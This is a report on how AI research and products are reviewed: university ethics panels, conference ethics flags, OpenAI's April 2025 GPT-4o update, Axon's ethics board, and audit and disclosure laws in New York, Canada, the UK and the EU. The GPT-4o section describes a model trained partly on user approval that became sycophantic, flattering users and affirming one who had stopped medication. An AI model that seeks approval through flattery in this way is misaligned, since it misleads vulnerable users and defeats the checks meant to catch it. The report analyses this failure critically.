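American universities have ethics boards for research on people, but these boards generally don't review research on algorithms. Under federal rules, they also should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A board might therefore check that volunteers in a study of stress at work consented, but not ask how employers would use a stress detector based on the findings.

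Stanford set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to examine the risks that research projects pose to society. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes its first year. Researchers who apply to the university's AI institute for a grant must also submit a statement, at least a page long, on their project's risks to society and the design choices that will reduce them. The institute first selects proposals on merit. The ESR then gives each one to at least two professors, one from a related field and one with a different perspective, who privately rate their concern from 1 to 5. After discussing the most worrying projects, the panel either clears a proposal or sends the researchers questions. The institute doesn't release the money until this process is over, but it makes the final decision. The ESR can therefore delay a grant and recommend against it, but can't refuse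 it.

One team proposed a stress detector for workplaces. The researchers recognised that oppressive employers might use it to monitor people, but promised only to take privacy seriously. The review panel asked for specific design features. The researchers replied with ways to protect their data, which didn't address what would happen once a company sold the technology. They then committed to explaining the privacy features and their importance in every paper from the project, and the panel accepted. This was a real concession, but an employer could still buy the detector without reading the papers.

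A team developing AI tutors made firmer commitments. The panel had asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers, and whether software meant to keep students enrolled would focus on those least likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present, test it with diverse groups of students, and work with experts on educational equity.

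### What the first year showed

The ESR reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for revisions to all six large grants and ten of the 35 smaller seed grants, and three projects went through more than one round. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one panel member had wanted to veto several.

An approval rate of 100% could mean that the researchers fixed every serious problem, or that the panel was reluctant to refuse anyone. The panel did raise a risk that the researchers hadn't mentioned in 26 of the 35 seed projects.

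Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey, and 58% of respondents said the process had influenced the design of their project. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. If the process had no influence on any of the 12 projects that didn't reply, the share across all 35 would be about 38%. All respondents were willing to go through the ESR again, but among those who hadn't needed to revise their proposals, 37% would do it again only if it was compulsory.

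Interviews with 16 of the researchers help clarify what "influenced" meant. Four named a concrete change, such as rethinking a project on buildings so that privacy became its main research question. Six expected the review to affect their work but hadn't got far enough to say how. Five reported no change. The last thought the panel's comments on data collection could have made a difference, but the team had already finished collecting data.

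Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't ask about researchers' attitudes beforehand, so some of these changes might have happened anyway. A few researchers had applied for the grant because it included an ethics review. The interviews also took place too early to check whether teams kept their promises.

Later reports describe a larger programme but don't fill these gaps. In a letter to the National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, counted more than 160 proposals reviewed, worth over $67 million. The panel or the researchers had identified a risk of bias in 80% of projects and of deliberate misuse in 61%. According to the letter, the ESR informs the funder when a project's risks still seem to outweigh its benefits, but the institute doesn't report how often this has happened or whether the funder then refused the money.

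The letter does describe one review that went further than anyone had planned. Researchers wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and they realised from the examples in the ESR's form that the same tool could help someone develop poisons. They promised to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel encouraged them to do more. The team consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the ESR for help. As a result, the ESR developed a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

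### What researchers do after the reviewers have gone

Comparing what researchers planned before a review with what they did afterwards would be more reliable than asking them whether the review changed their work. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. ICLR's reviewers come from outside the teams they assess, so this isn't internal review, but the study shows what can happen when reviewers have power over a project only briefly.

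ICLR reviewers can tick a box to flag an ethical problem in a paper. The conference publishes its reviews and even the papers it rejects, so Nishi and colleagues could search for later versions of flagged papers. They found 446 and read each alongside the flagged version to see what had changed.

In 217 pairs, nothing related to the ethical concern had changed. In another 153, the authors had mainly changed how they wrote about the concern, for example by adding a paragraph on limitations. They had changed their methods or procedures in only 76 papers, or 17%, for example by adding a safety test, introducing a consent process or removing information that identified people.

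The other 83% of flags didn't necessarily fail, since some flags are mistaken and others ask for safeguards that already exist. Nishi and colleagues read the full review history of 25 papers, chosen to cover a range of outcomes, and in six the authors had already been following the relevant practice. The study also misses authors who dropped a project because of a flag. But some of the 76 changes may have had nothing to do with the reviewers. A comparison with similar papers that received no flag would have helped show the flags' effect.

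In the 25 histories, authors often replied to ethical criticism at length and partly accepted it while reviewers could still raise the paper's score. After ICLR rejected the paper, they submitted it elsewhere, often without the concessions, to people who hadn't seen the criticism. Usually only one of the three to five original reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so there was a good chance that nobody would raise it again. One author told Nishi and colleagues that peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers".

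Inside a company, too, reviewers might turn down a plan to score video interviews, and another team might propose it to a different panel a year later. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper, and that an independent ethics reviewer assess whether the concern remains. A company could do this more easily than a conference because it can keep the objection in the project's records.

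The ESR reviews projects much earlier than ICLR does, usually before researchers have collected their data, but it too has little power over them once the institute has released the money. Bernstein and colleagues therefore planned to review each project again when the researchers submitted their annual report to the funder.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT, even though some of its own testers had doubts about it. OpenAI later explained in detail how this had happened. The update turned out to be sycophantic in ways that went beyond flattery, such as encouraging impulsive decisions and making angry users angrier. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. The chatbot replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth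 so clearly and powerfully."

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model's sycophancy began in training. OpenAI has a model write many responses, rates them using several "reward signals", and makes the highly rated ones more likely. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, including some to the model's memory, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

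The update then went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, conversation and personality | Results generally looked good |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
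| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to be sycophantic and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The testers hadn't identified the problem either, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. Only the safety tests could block a release. OpenAI also tested for problems such as deception, but mostly to track progress.

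OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few experts' unease was enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It released the update, mainly because the trial users liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The user trial was poor evidence of whether the model flattered users. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, then used the same kind of rating to help decide whether it was ready. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in both training and the trial. The expert testers were more useful because they judged something other than user approval.

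OpenAI could have delayed the release while someone turned the testers' vague feeling into a test. For example, testers could have given the old and new models 200 messages in which users described a bad plan, and counted how often each model praised it. A vague feeling is a weak reason to cancel a release, and testers may often feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless, though OpenAI doesn't report how often this happens.

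OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, users' reactions and the company's own monitoring had revealed a problem that the review had missed, but the public had already been using the model for days. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

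OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

- It would treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even without a precise measure and even when user trials looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would improve its automated tests and user trials, and check more thoroughly whether models followed the Model Spec.
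- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise matters most because it would have given the testers' doubts some influence. In July 2025, Georgetown Law concluded that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had carried out its corrective actions. The company had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

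The evidence is better for the promise to improve testing. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI created new sets of tests, including one on emotional reliance, and reported that an update had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. The addendum also partly meets the promise to explain smaller updates, although OpenAI published it 24 days after the update.

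Better test results don't show that a bad result would have stopped the release. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public case of OpenAI holding back a model because of its personality. The company may still have kept its promise, since outsiders rarely hear about launches that don't happen. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing how many updates it delays or cancels each year because of the model's behaviour.

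### Axon and its ethics board

Axon, which sells Taser stun guns and body cameras to police forces, has both followed and ignored the advice of outside experts. Its AI Ethics Board was unusually independent. The Policing Project, a group at New York University, staffed the board and published its conclusions, according to the group's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off its products*.

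In 2019 the board advised Axon not to put face recognition in its cameras, concluding that the technology "is not currently reliable enough to ethically justify its use" (quoted in Biometric Update's *Axon pledges not to add facial biometrics to body cameras*). Axon agreed. The company supplied cameras and software to 47 of the 69 largest American police forces, so the decision could affect many people.

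The board probably deserves much, but not all, of the credit. *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press article in the Daily Herald, also describes pressure from civil liberties campaigners and a wider debate about racial injustice, which helped push several technology companies to stop selling face recognition to the police. Board members also mention a less well-known success, in which Axon withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media.

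Axon's next big dispute with the board was about a drone that could fire a Taser. The company proposed a small trial in which police would use the drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board took the possibility of saving lives seriously and drew up safeguards, such as never letting the drone fire autonomously and requiring police to get legislators' approval. But in May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the trial. According to the Policing Project, the majority worried about existing misuse of Tasers, including on children and people under restraint, and doubted that every police force would enforce the rules.

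Axon could reasonably have disagreed with the majority, as four board members did, but its next step is harder to defend. On 2 June, shortly after a gunman killed children at a school in Uvalde, Texas, it announced plans to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, along with cameras that could stream live video. Axon had never asked the board to evaluate this use. Members had pleaded with the company to hold back and had warned it for years against constant live surveillance.

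Nine of the 12 members of Axon's AI Ethics Board resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only", but that Axon had broken its commitment to consult them.

Axon then paused the project, apparently because of public criticism and the resignations rather than the vote. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, admitted that the company's enthusiasm had "led us to move quickly", according to Government Fleet, a trade publication. In a statement quoted in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, he called it unfortunate that members had left before the company could address their questions.

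The pause didn't last. The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school* reports that Smith announced partnerships with drone companies at a conference the following winter. Axon later bought a military drone maker, as described in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

Axon also reopened the question of face recognition. In December 2025 it began a trial in Edmonton, Canada, using software to compare faces filmed by about 50 officers' cameras with a watch list of about 7,000 people. The officers did not learn of any matches while on patrol. The board had objected that the technology was unreliable, so it was reasonable for Axon to reconsider as the technology improved. But Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, wanted evidence of that improvement and said Axon should disclose its evaluations. Axon acknowledged that distance,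 lighting and camera angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin.

### Why objections lose

Employees who object have more to lose than Axon's board members did. Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who work on AI ethics, including current and former employees of technology companies, and found that those who advocate for ethical AI face significant structural risks. If someone at the hiring company delays the screening model by a month, managers will know who caused the delay and what it cost, but nobody may ever know if it prevented harm to applicants. The person objecting therefore needs some protection, or a manager who is willing to take the blame.

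Release schedules add to the pressure. Georgetown Law cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing shortly before the GPT-4o update. The testers still voiced their doubts before the launch, so this doesn't show that a lack of time caused the mistake. But a short schedule makes it harder to stop and investigate, as their doubts warranted.

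It may also be unclear who has the authority to stop a project. Bernstein and colleagues cite earlier research in which nobody could say who was responsible for ethics within an organisation. Georgetown Law asks who approved the GPT-4o update and who was accountable for releasing it. In its account, OpenAI wrote only that "we decided to launch the model". At the hiring company, the lawyers, the data team and the head of recruitment might each have doubts but assume that someone else will act on them, and the release will go ahead if nobody does.

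Some reviews happen after the main decision. In Edmonton, police sent their privacy assessment to Alberta's privacy commissioner on the day they announced the face recognition trial. Her office was still working out its response while the trial was running, so she had no chance to raise problems before it began.

Reviewers can cause this kind of failure too. One engineer told Bernstein and colleagues that the ESR's final round of questions felt like "busy work", because the answers would not change the research and the panel just wanted a response. Researchers who expect this will probably learn to write answers that satisfy the panel, much as the ICLR authors did.

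### What gives a review force

Giving reviewers control over money or release seems to help by bringing in people who wouldn't volunteer, such as the researchers who would return to the ESR only if they had to. It also seems to make teams prepare, though fear of embarrassment may have mattered as much as money. One engineer said that colleagues spent two hours thinking of bad uses for their technology because they knew the panel would read their statement and didn't want to be embarrassed.

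The ICLR study gives some direct evidence that reviewers' control matters, because the same authors responded differently to the same criticism once the reviewers no longer had power over the paper. But it doesn't show that control is enough. ICLR's reviewers could keep a paper out of one conference, yet most authors whose papers were rejected did not change their methods. The ESR could withhold funding but never used that power to stop a project, so nobody knows whether the institute would have supported a refusal.

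Control isn't always necessary either. Axon's ethics board had none in 2019, and the company still took its advice. Advice may work when the company gives up little by following it or when the public already agrees with it, and fail when managers badly want the product. We can't tell from these cases, partly because disputes are more likely to become public than quiet agreements.

Independence affects what reviewers can say more than what they can decide. Axon's board members could publish their objections and resign without losing their main jobs. OpenAI's testers were employees, and the public learned of their doubts only because the company chose to disclose them. But the testers used the models constantly and knew how earlier versions behaved, so they noticed something an outside board might have missed. A company probably needs both kinds of reviewer. At Stanford, panel members reviewed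 other professors at their own university, so the ESR kept their names off the first round of comments to protect working relationships.

**A right of appeal** could protect either side. Developers need one when reviewers have misunderstood the project. When the ESR asked a team how it would share its sea-level findings with indigenous communities near the ice, the researchers explained that living near an ice sheet didn't make a community's sea level change more. The panel accepted this and dropped the question. The researchers were able to correct the panel's mistake in an ordinary conversation, without a formal appeal.

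Reviewers also need a way to appeal when managers overrule them. Axon's ethics board members had no formal way to challenge the company's decision, so they resigned, which drew attention but ended their influence over later products. None of these cases tested a formal appeal, so the argument for one rests on common sense. Its value would depend largely on who hears it. An appeal to the executive in charge of sales would mostly give developers a way around the reviewers, whereas a committee of the company's directors might be less committed to the release date.

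There are also reasons to limit reviewers' power. No one in the ESR survey strongly disagreed that the panel should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, and 11 of the 16 interviewees supported this to some degree. But some engineers feared that a panel would block important research because of harms that might never occur. A medical researcher pointed out that the ESR would face no consequences for approving a harmful project, and questioned how much authority it should have without them. A panel that wrongly refused a good project would face no consequences either. To hold its reviewers accountable, the hiring company could publish their decisions with reasons and check a sample a year later, including refusals.

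## What happened when laws required audits, assessments and disclosure?

A company that sets up its own reviewers can ignore them, as Axon did. Several governments have made audits, impact assessments or public records compulsory. The results show what happens when organisations that would never have volunteered have to take part.

| Law or policy | Who must act | What they must do | Who checks |
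|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers using certain hiring tools | Get a yearly bias audit, publish a summary, notify candidates | A city department, mainly after complaints |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | Publish an impact assessment and adopt the safeguards its score requires | Mainly a senior official in the same department |
| The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central government departments | Publish a record of each tool | The government's own digital service |
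| The EU's AI Act, for high-risk systems | Mainly developers | Manage risks, write documentation, allow for human oversight, assess the system | Usually the developer, then national authorities |

### The calculation in New York's law

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use certain hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which has enforced the law since July 2023, explains the rules in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using a tool on them. Auditors need no official approval, but they can't work for the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a financial interest in either.

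The auditor compares how the tool treats each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. To do this, the auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects or, if the tool gives scores, the share that scores above the median score for all candidates. The auditor then divides each group's share by that of the group with the highest share to get its impact ratio. The four-fifths rule uses the same kind of ratio, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

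Using the median can make a tool look fairer than it is in practice. Suppose the hiring company's model scores 500 men and 500 women, and 270 of the men and 230 of the women score above the median. The rates are 54% and 46%, so the published summary would give the women's impact ratio as 0.85. But recruiters interview only the 100 highest scorers, 62 men and 38 women. That is 12.4% of the men and 7.6% of the women, a ratio of 0.61.

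The auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. With 1,000 candidates, the auditor could leave out a group of 19, and applicants from that group would learn nothing about how the tool treats them.

Employers can rely on an audit that pools data from several companies if they contributed their own data or are using the tool for the first time. The companies don't have to be hiring for similar jobs. An employer choosing sales staff with a tool could therefore rely on an audit that mostly covered warehouse applicants.

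Local Law 144 makes an audit a condition of using a tool, but a bad result has no direct consequence under the law. According to DCWP's guidance, the law requires no particular action after an audit, although other laws against discrimination still apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

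### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

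If a recruiter gives the model's score a weight of 45% and her own reading of the application 55%, her employer can treat the model as outside the law. A competitor that uses the same software but reverses the weights needs an audit. Applicants can't see these weights, and many recruiters probably couldn't state their own.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out how many employers had complied. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for jobs, spending up to half an hour on each. The search and a follow-up survey found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Only 11 had published both.

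The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, while others may have sent their notices by email or decided that their tools were outside the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", where someone who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One of the other three said it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. The law affected that employer's decisions, but nobody knows whether its applicants were better off.

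The sample came mainly from employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, so compliance may be different for, say, warehouse jobs.

### Why the published results looked so good

In the reports that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), a companion study based on 16 interviews with people in the auditing industry, concluded that Local Law 144 had not established an effective auditing regime. Some interviewees, however, said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market would fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

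Employers have a financial reason to hide a bad audit. At the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, one violation that lasted all year would cost $547,500, but publishing evidence of discrimination could lead to a far more expensive lawsuit. Wright and colleagues know of an employer that took down a report with low ratios for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

Selective publication therefore seems likely, but it may not be the only cause, because comparing scores with the median can also produce flattering ratios. Employers omitted another 20% of the ratios because the groups were too small, and most of these were for indigenous people.

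Wright and colleagues also found no report with enough explanation to help someone decide whether to apply. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected all the reports they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 covering 116 audits. They judged them incomplete evaluations of bias, although some employers and vendors had implied they were complete.

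An audit of a public employment service in Barcelona found gaps between women and men that didn't show in the overall hiring figures. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports that women were 51.5% of the people registered with the service and 49.8% of those hired, but were shortlisted at 0.76 times the rate of men for full-time jobs and 0.79 times for jobs with mid-range salaries. The service's records didn't include candidates' qualifications, so these gaps could have causes other than discrimination. A New York audit of the shortlisting stage might detect an overall gap, but the auditor wouldn't have to separate jobs by hours or salary.

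### How New York enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The resulting report, published in December 2025, called it "ineffective". DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.)

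DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, including doubts about the independence of the companies' auditors and the data they used. DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. More importantly, all 32 companies had already published audits, so DCWP could find mistakes in those audits but not employers that had ignored the law altogether.

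DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but the department had hardly looked for any. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and check published audits more closely. But it declined to study why so few people complained, set up a way of finding violations without complaints, or fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

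Enforcement may now become stricter. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, has a bigger budget, more staff and a new research division. His priorities include algorithmic decisions, pricing and subscriptions, so it is too early to say how much attention hiring tools will get. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but it leaves the duties in Local Law 144 unchanged.

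### Canada's impact assessment

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to publish an impact assessment before they start using a system to make or support administrative decisions, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The assessment is a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, with 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it.

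The answers to the risk questions produce a score. A score of up to 25% of the maximum puts the system at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III, and anything higher at Level IV. If the department earns at least 80% of the points available for reducing risk, the tool takes 15% off the risk score.

The duties get stricter at higher levels. A system can make decisions without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. From Level II upwards, the department also needs a review by at least one expert, who may work for the government.

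Suppose a system for assessing benefit claims scores 55%, which puts it at Level III. If the department earns enough points for reducing risk, the score falls to 0.85 × 55, or about 47%. That moves the system to Level II, where a person no longer has to make each final decision. This rewards departments for adding safeguards, but it also lets a department's answers about its own safeguards remove one of the most important protections for claimants.

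Departments must update the assessment on a schedule and when they change the system's function or scope. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new assessment after significant modifications, but not after routine work such as security patches.

There is less evidence on whether departments comply. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, reports that the federal police and the departments responsible for employment, transport and veterans have used the assessment. In November 2025 the government released its first register of federal AI systems, and Das and Ahmed (2026) analysed all 409 entries. The directive covers only administrative decisions, so many of these systems may not need an assessment. There appears to be no public count of how many need one and how many of those have one. Das and Ahmed warn against treating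 such a register as a neutral picture of what the government does, because how officials design it affects what outsiders can hold them accountable for.

The government has recognised problems with the directive's scope, periodic review, expert review and publication timing, which GCcollab's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists among the challenges. GCcollab's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) shows that in November 2024 officials proposed requiring departments to "complete, approve and publish" an assessment instead of to "complete and release" it. These documents suggest that departments had trouble with the process, but they don't measure how often departments skipped it.

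### Public records in the United Kingdom

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a common form for publishing how and why they use algorithmic tools. The government made it compulsory for central departments in 2024. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in government, 2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months.

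*UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's website, reports that there were 125 records under the standard by April 2026. According to the article, by the end of 2025 departments had published a record for every tool covered by the rules that they had identified by March that year. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* counts 136 records from 73 public bodies.

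Departments therefore appear to have covered the government's own list, but that list left out their attached public bodies and any tools adopted later. Apparently no one has independently counted the systems in use, so outsiders can't calculate what share have a record. Some tools may also be exempt. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows officials to withhold information that could endanger people, hinder the police, damage someone's commercial interests or help people cheat the system.

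In March 2026 the government analysed the published records to assess whether they improve public understanding and trust, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. This analysis can show whether the records are clear, but researchers would have to ask members of the public to learn whether the records affected their trust.

Australian federal agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025, but a year later the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many agencies' statements were hard to find or uninformative.

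### What the EU requires of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act goes further than these laws by regulating how developers build some systems as well as what they disclose. It treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Most of the duties fall on the "provider", normally the developer. The hiring company would be a provider because it built its own screening model.

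| Duty | What the Act requires | What the hiring company might do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify risks to health, safety and basic rights, reduce them, and test the system against limits set in advance. Repeat this throughout the system's life. | Measure how often the model rejects good applicants with career breaks, and set a limit before testing |
| Technical documentation | Record how the system works, its data, tests and limitations before release, and keep the record up to date | Record that the training data exclude everyone the company turned away |
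| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its results and stop it | Let recruiters shortlist someone with a low score, and train them to do so |
| Conformity assessment | Check that the system meets the requirements, and sign a declaration that it does | Compare the system and its documents with each requirement |

For hiring systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The Act requires outside assessors mainly for some biometric systems, such as certain kinds of face recognition, and for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The provider of a hiring system could therefore judge its model's remaining risks acceptable and declare the model compliant before any outsider examines it. National authorities can demand the documents later. A large company that breaks these rules can be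 fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act also lets providers decide that a system on the high-risk list is exempt because it does not pose a significant risk, for example if it only performs a narrow clerical task, but they must document their reasons. This exception does not cover systems that profile people. A model that scores applicants on their personal characteristics would normally count as profiling, so an employer couldn't avoid the Act by giving the score a little less weight, as it could in New York.

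A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. But if a system keeps learning after release, the provider can describe planned changes in the original assessment, and later changes that fit the description don't require a new one. This could spare companies a great deal of repeated work. If the description is too broad, it could also let a model drift far from the version the company first assessed.

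### The timetable in December 2026

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for hiring systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the law was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay was partly to give companies access to the technical standards that turn the Act's general requirements into specific procedures.

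| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models released before August 2025 must also comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring software |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

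The Omnibus also made it easier to test for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus extended the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This matters because a developer can't compare a model's results for different ethnic groups without knowing, or guessing, who belongs to each.

Developers of general-purpose models must already prepare technical documentation for regulators, give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' abilities and limits, adopt a policy on copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk". Developers of models that pose such a risk must also test for and reduce it, protect the models from attackers and report serious incidents.

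Regulators can therefore ask for details, such as a model's size and architecture, that several leading companies left out of their voluntary disclosures. The public gets much less, mainly the summary of the training data. As of December 2026, the Commission has been able to issue fines for only four months, so there has been little time to see whether this power makes the documents more accurate.

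### Paperwork or weak enforcement?

One explanation for this record comes from the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research on American civil rights law. She argued in the 1990s that employers often respond to vague laws by creating policies and departments that look like compliance. These may change little about hiring and promotion, yet judges can come to accept them as evidence that an employer obeyed the law. If this theory of symbolic compliance applies to machine learning, laws that require audits and assessments will lead organizations to produce many documents but improve few systems.

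New York's published audits fit this theory fairly well. Employers could post a table of ratios, and even bad ratios did not oblige them to change the tool. But most of the employers that Wright and colleagues examined posted nothing, and more of them should have published an audit if it were an easy way to look law-abiding. The shortage of audits seems to have more to do with the law itself, which employers could easily decide didn't apply to them and had little reason to fear.

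The other explanation is that governments enforced the laws too weakly to test these practices properly. The Comptroller's findings support this for New York, where the city barely checked the employers that had published audits and left the others alone. Better enforcement would almost certainly have produced more reports, but whether it would have made hiring fairer is much less clear, since an employer could publish a ratio of 0.60 every year and comply fully with Local Law 144. Any improvement would have had to come indirectly, from embarrassment, lawsuits or applicants going elsewhere.

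The two explanations also overlap. Edelman expected symbolic responses particularly where a law is ambiguous, concerns procedures more than results, and has weak enforcement. Local Law 144 meets all three conditions, so her theory predicts its poor results. But we can't infer from them what would happen under a clear law with regular inspections and a duty to fix bad results.

The British records are a better test of whether paperwork changes anything, because departments did produce them. Researchers could look for tools that a department altered or dropped while preparing a record, but the published counts don't include such changes. Canada's directive is more promising in one respect, since its assessment can require a person to make the final decision. An inspector could check whether that person really decides or just approves whatever the system recommends.

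Violating the EU's duties for high-risk systems will carry larger fines than violating New York's law. But developers of hiring software will still assess their own work, so a careless assessment may go unnoticed unless the authorities inspect some systems before anyone complains. New York's experience suggests that few applicants will complain, since most won't know that a model rejected them.

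## Can a good process show that a system is ethical?

When a developer declares under the EU's AI Act that its hiring software complies, much of the supporting file will describe what the developer did, such as assessing risks, documenting its data and training the people who oversee the system. Applicants, however, care whether the software treats them fairly. Process-based assurance is confidence in a system based on how people developed it, not on direct evidence of how it behaves. Most of the practices in this report offer at least some assurance of this kind, so it matters how much it is worth.

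### From "we followed the process" to "the system is fair"

Companies rarely spell out how they get from a good process to an ethical system. The hiring company's reasoning would be that its review process is good and it followed that process, so the screening model is fair to applicants. That conclusion needs three further assumptions.

- The process finds the faults that matter. A review that compares only men and women won't reveal that the model rejects good applicants who have taken career breaks.
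- The company acts on what the process finds. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update, and the company released it anyway.
- The system and setting that reviewers examined match the ones in use. Retraining the model, moving the cut-off or rejecting low scorers automatically can each break the match.

How likely an approved system is to be faulty depends on how common faults are and how accurately the review detects them. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 screening systems go through the same review and 200 of them have a serious fault. If the review catches 60% of the faulty systems and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, then 80 faulty systems and 720 sound ones pass. The share of systems with a serious fault falls from 20% before the review to 10% among those approved.

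| What happens | Systems released | Faulty ones among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| One review | 800 | 80 | 10% |
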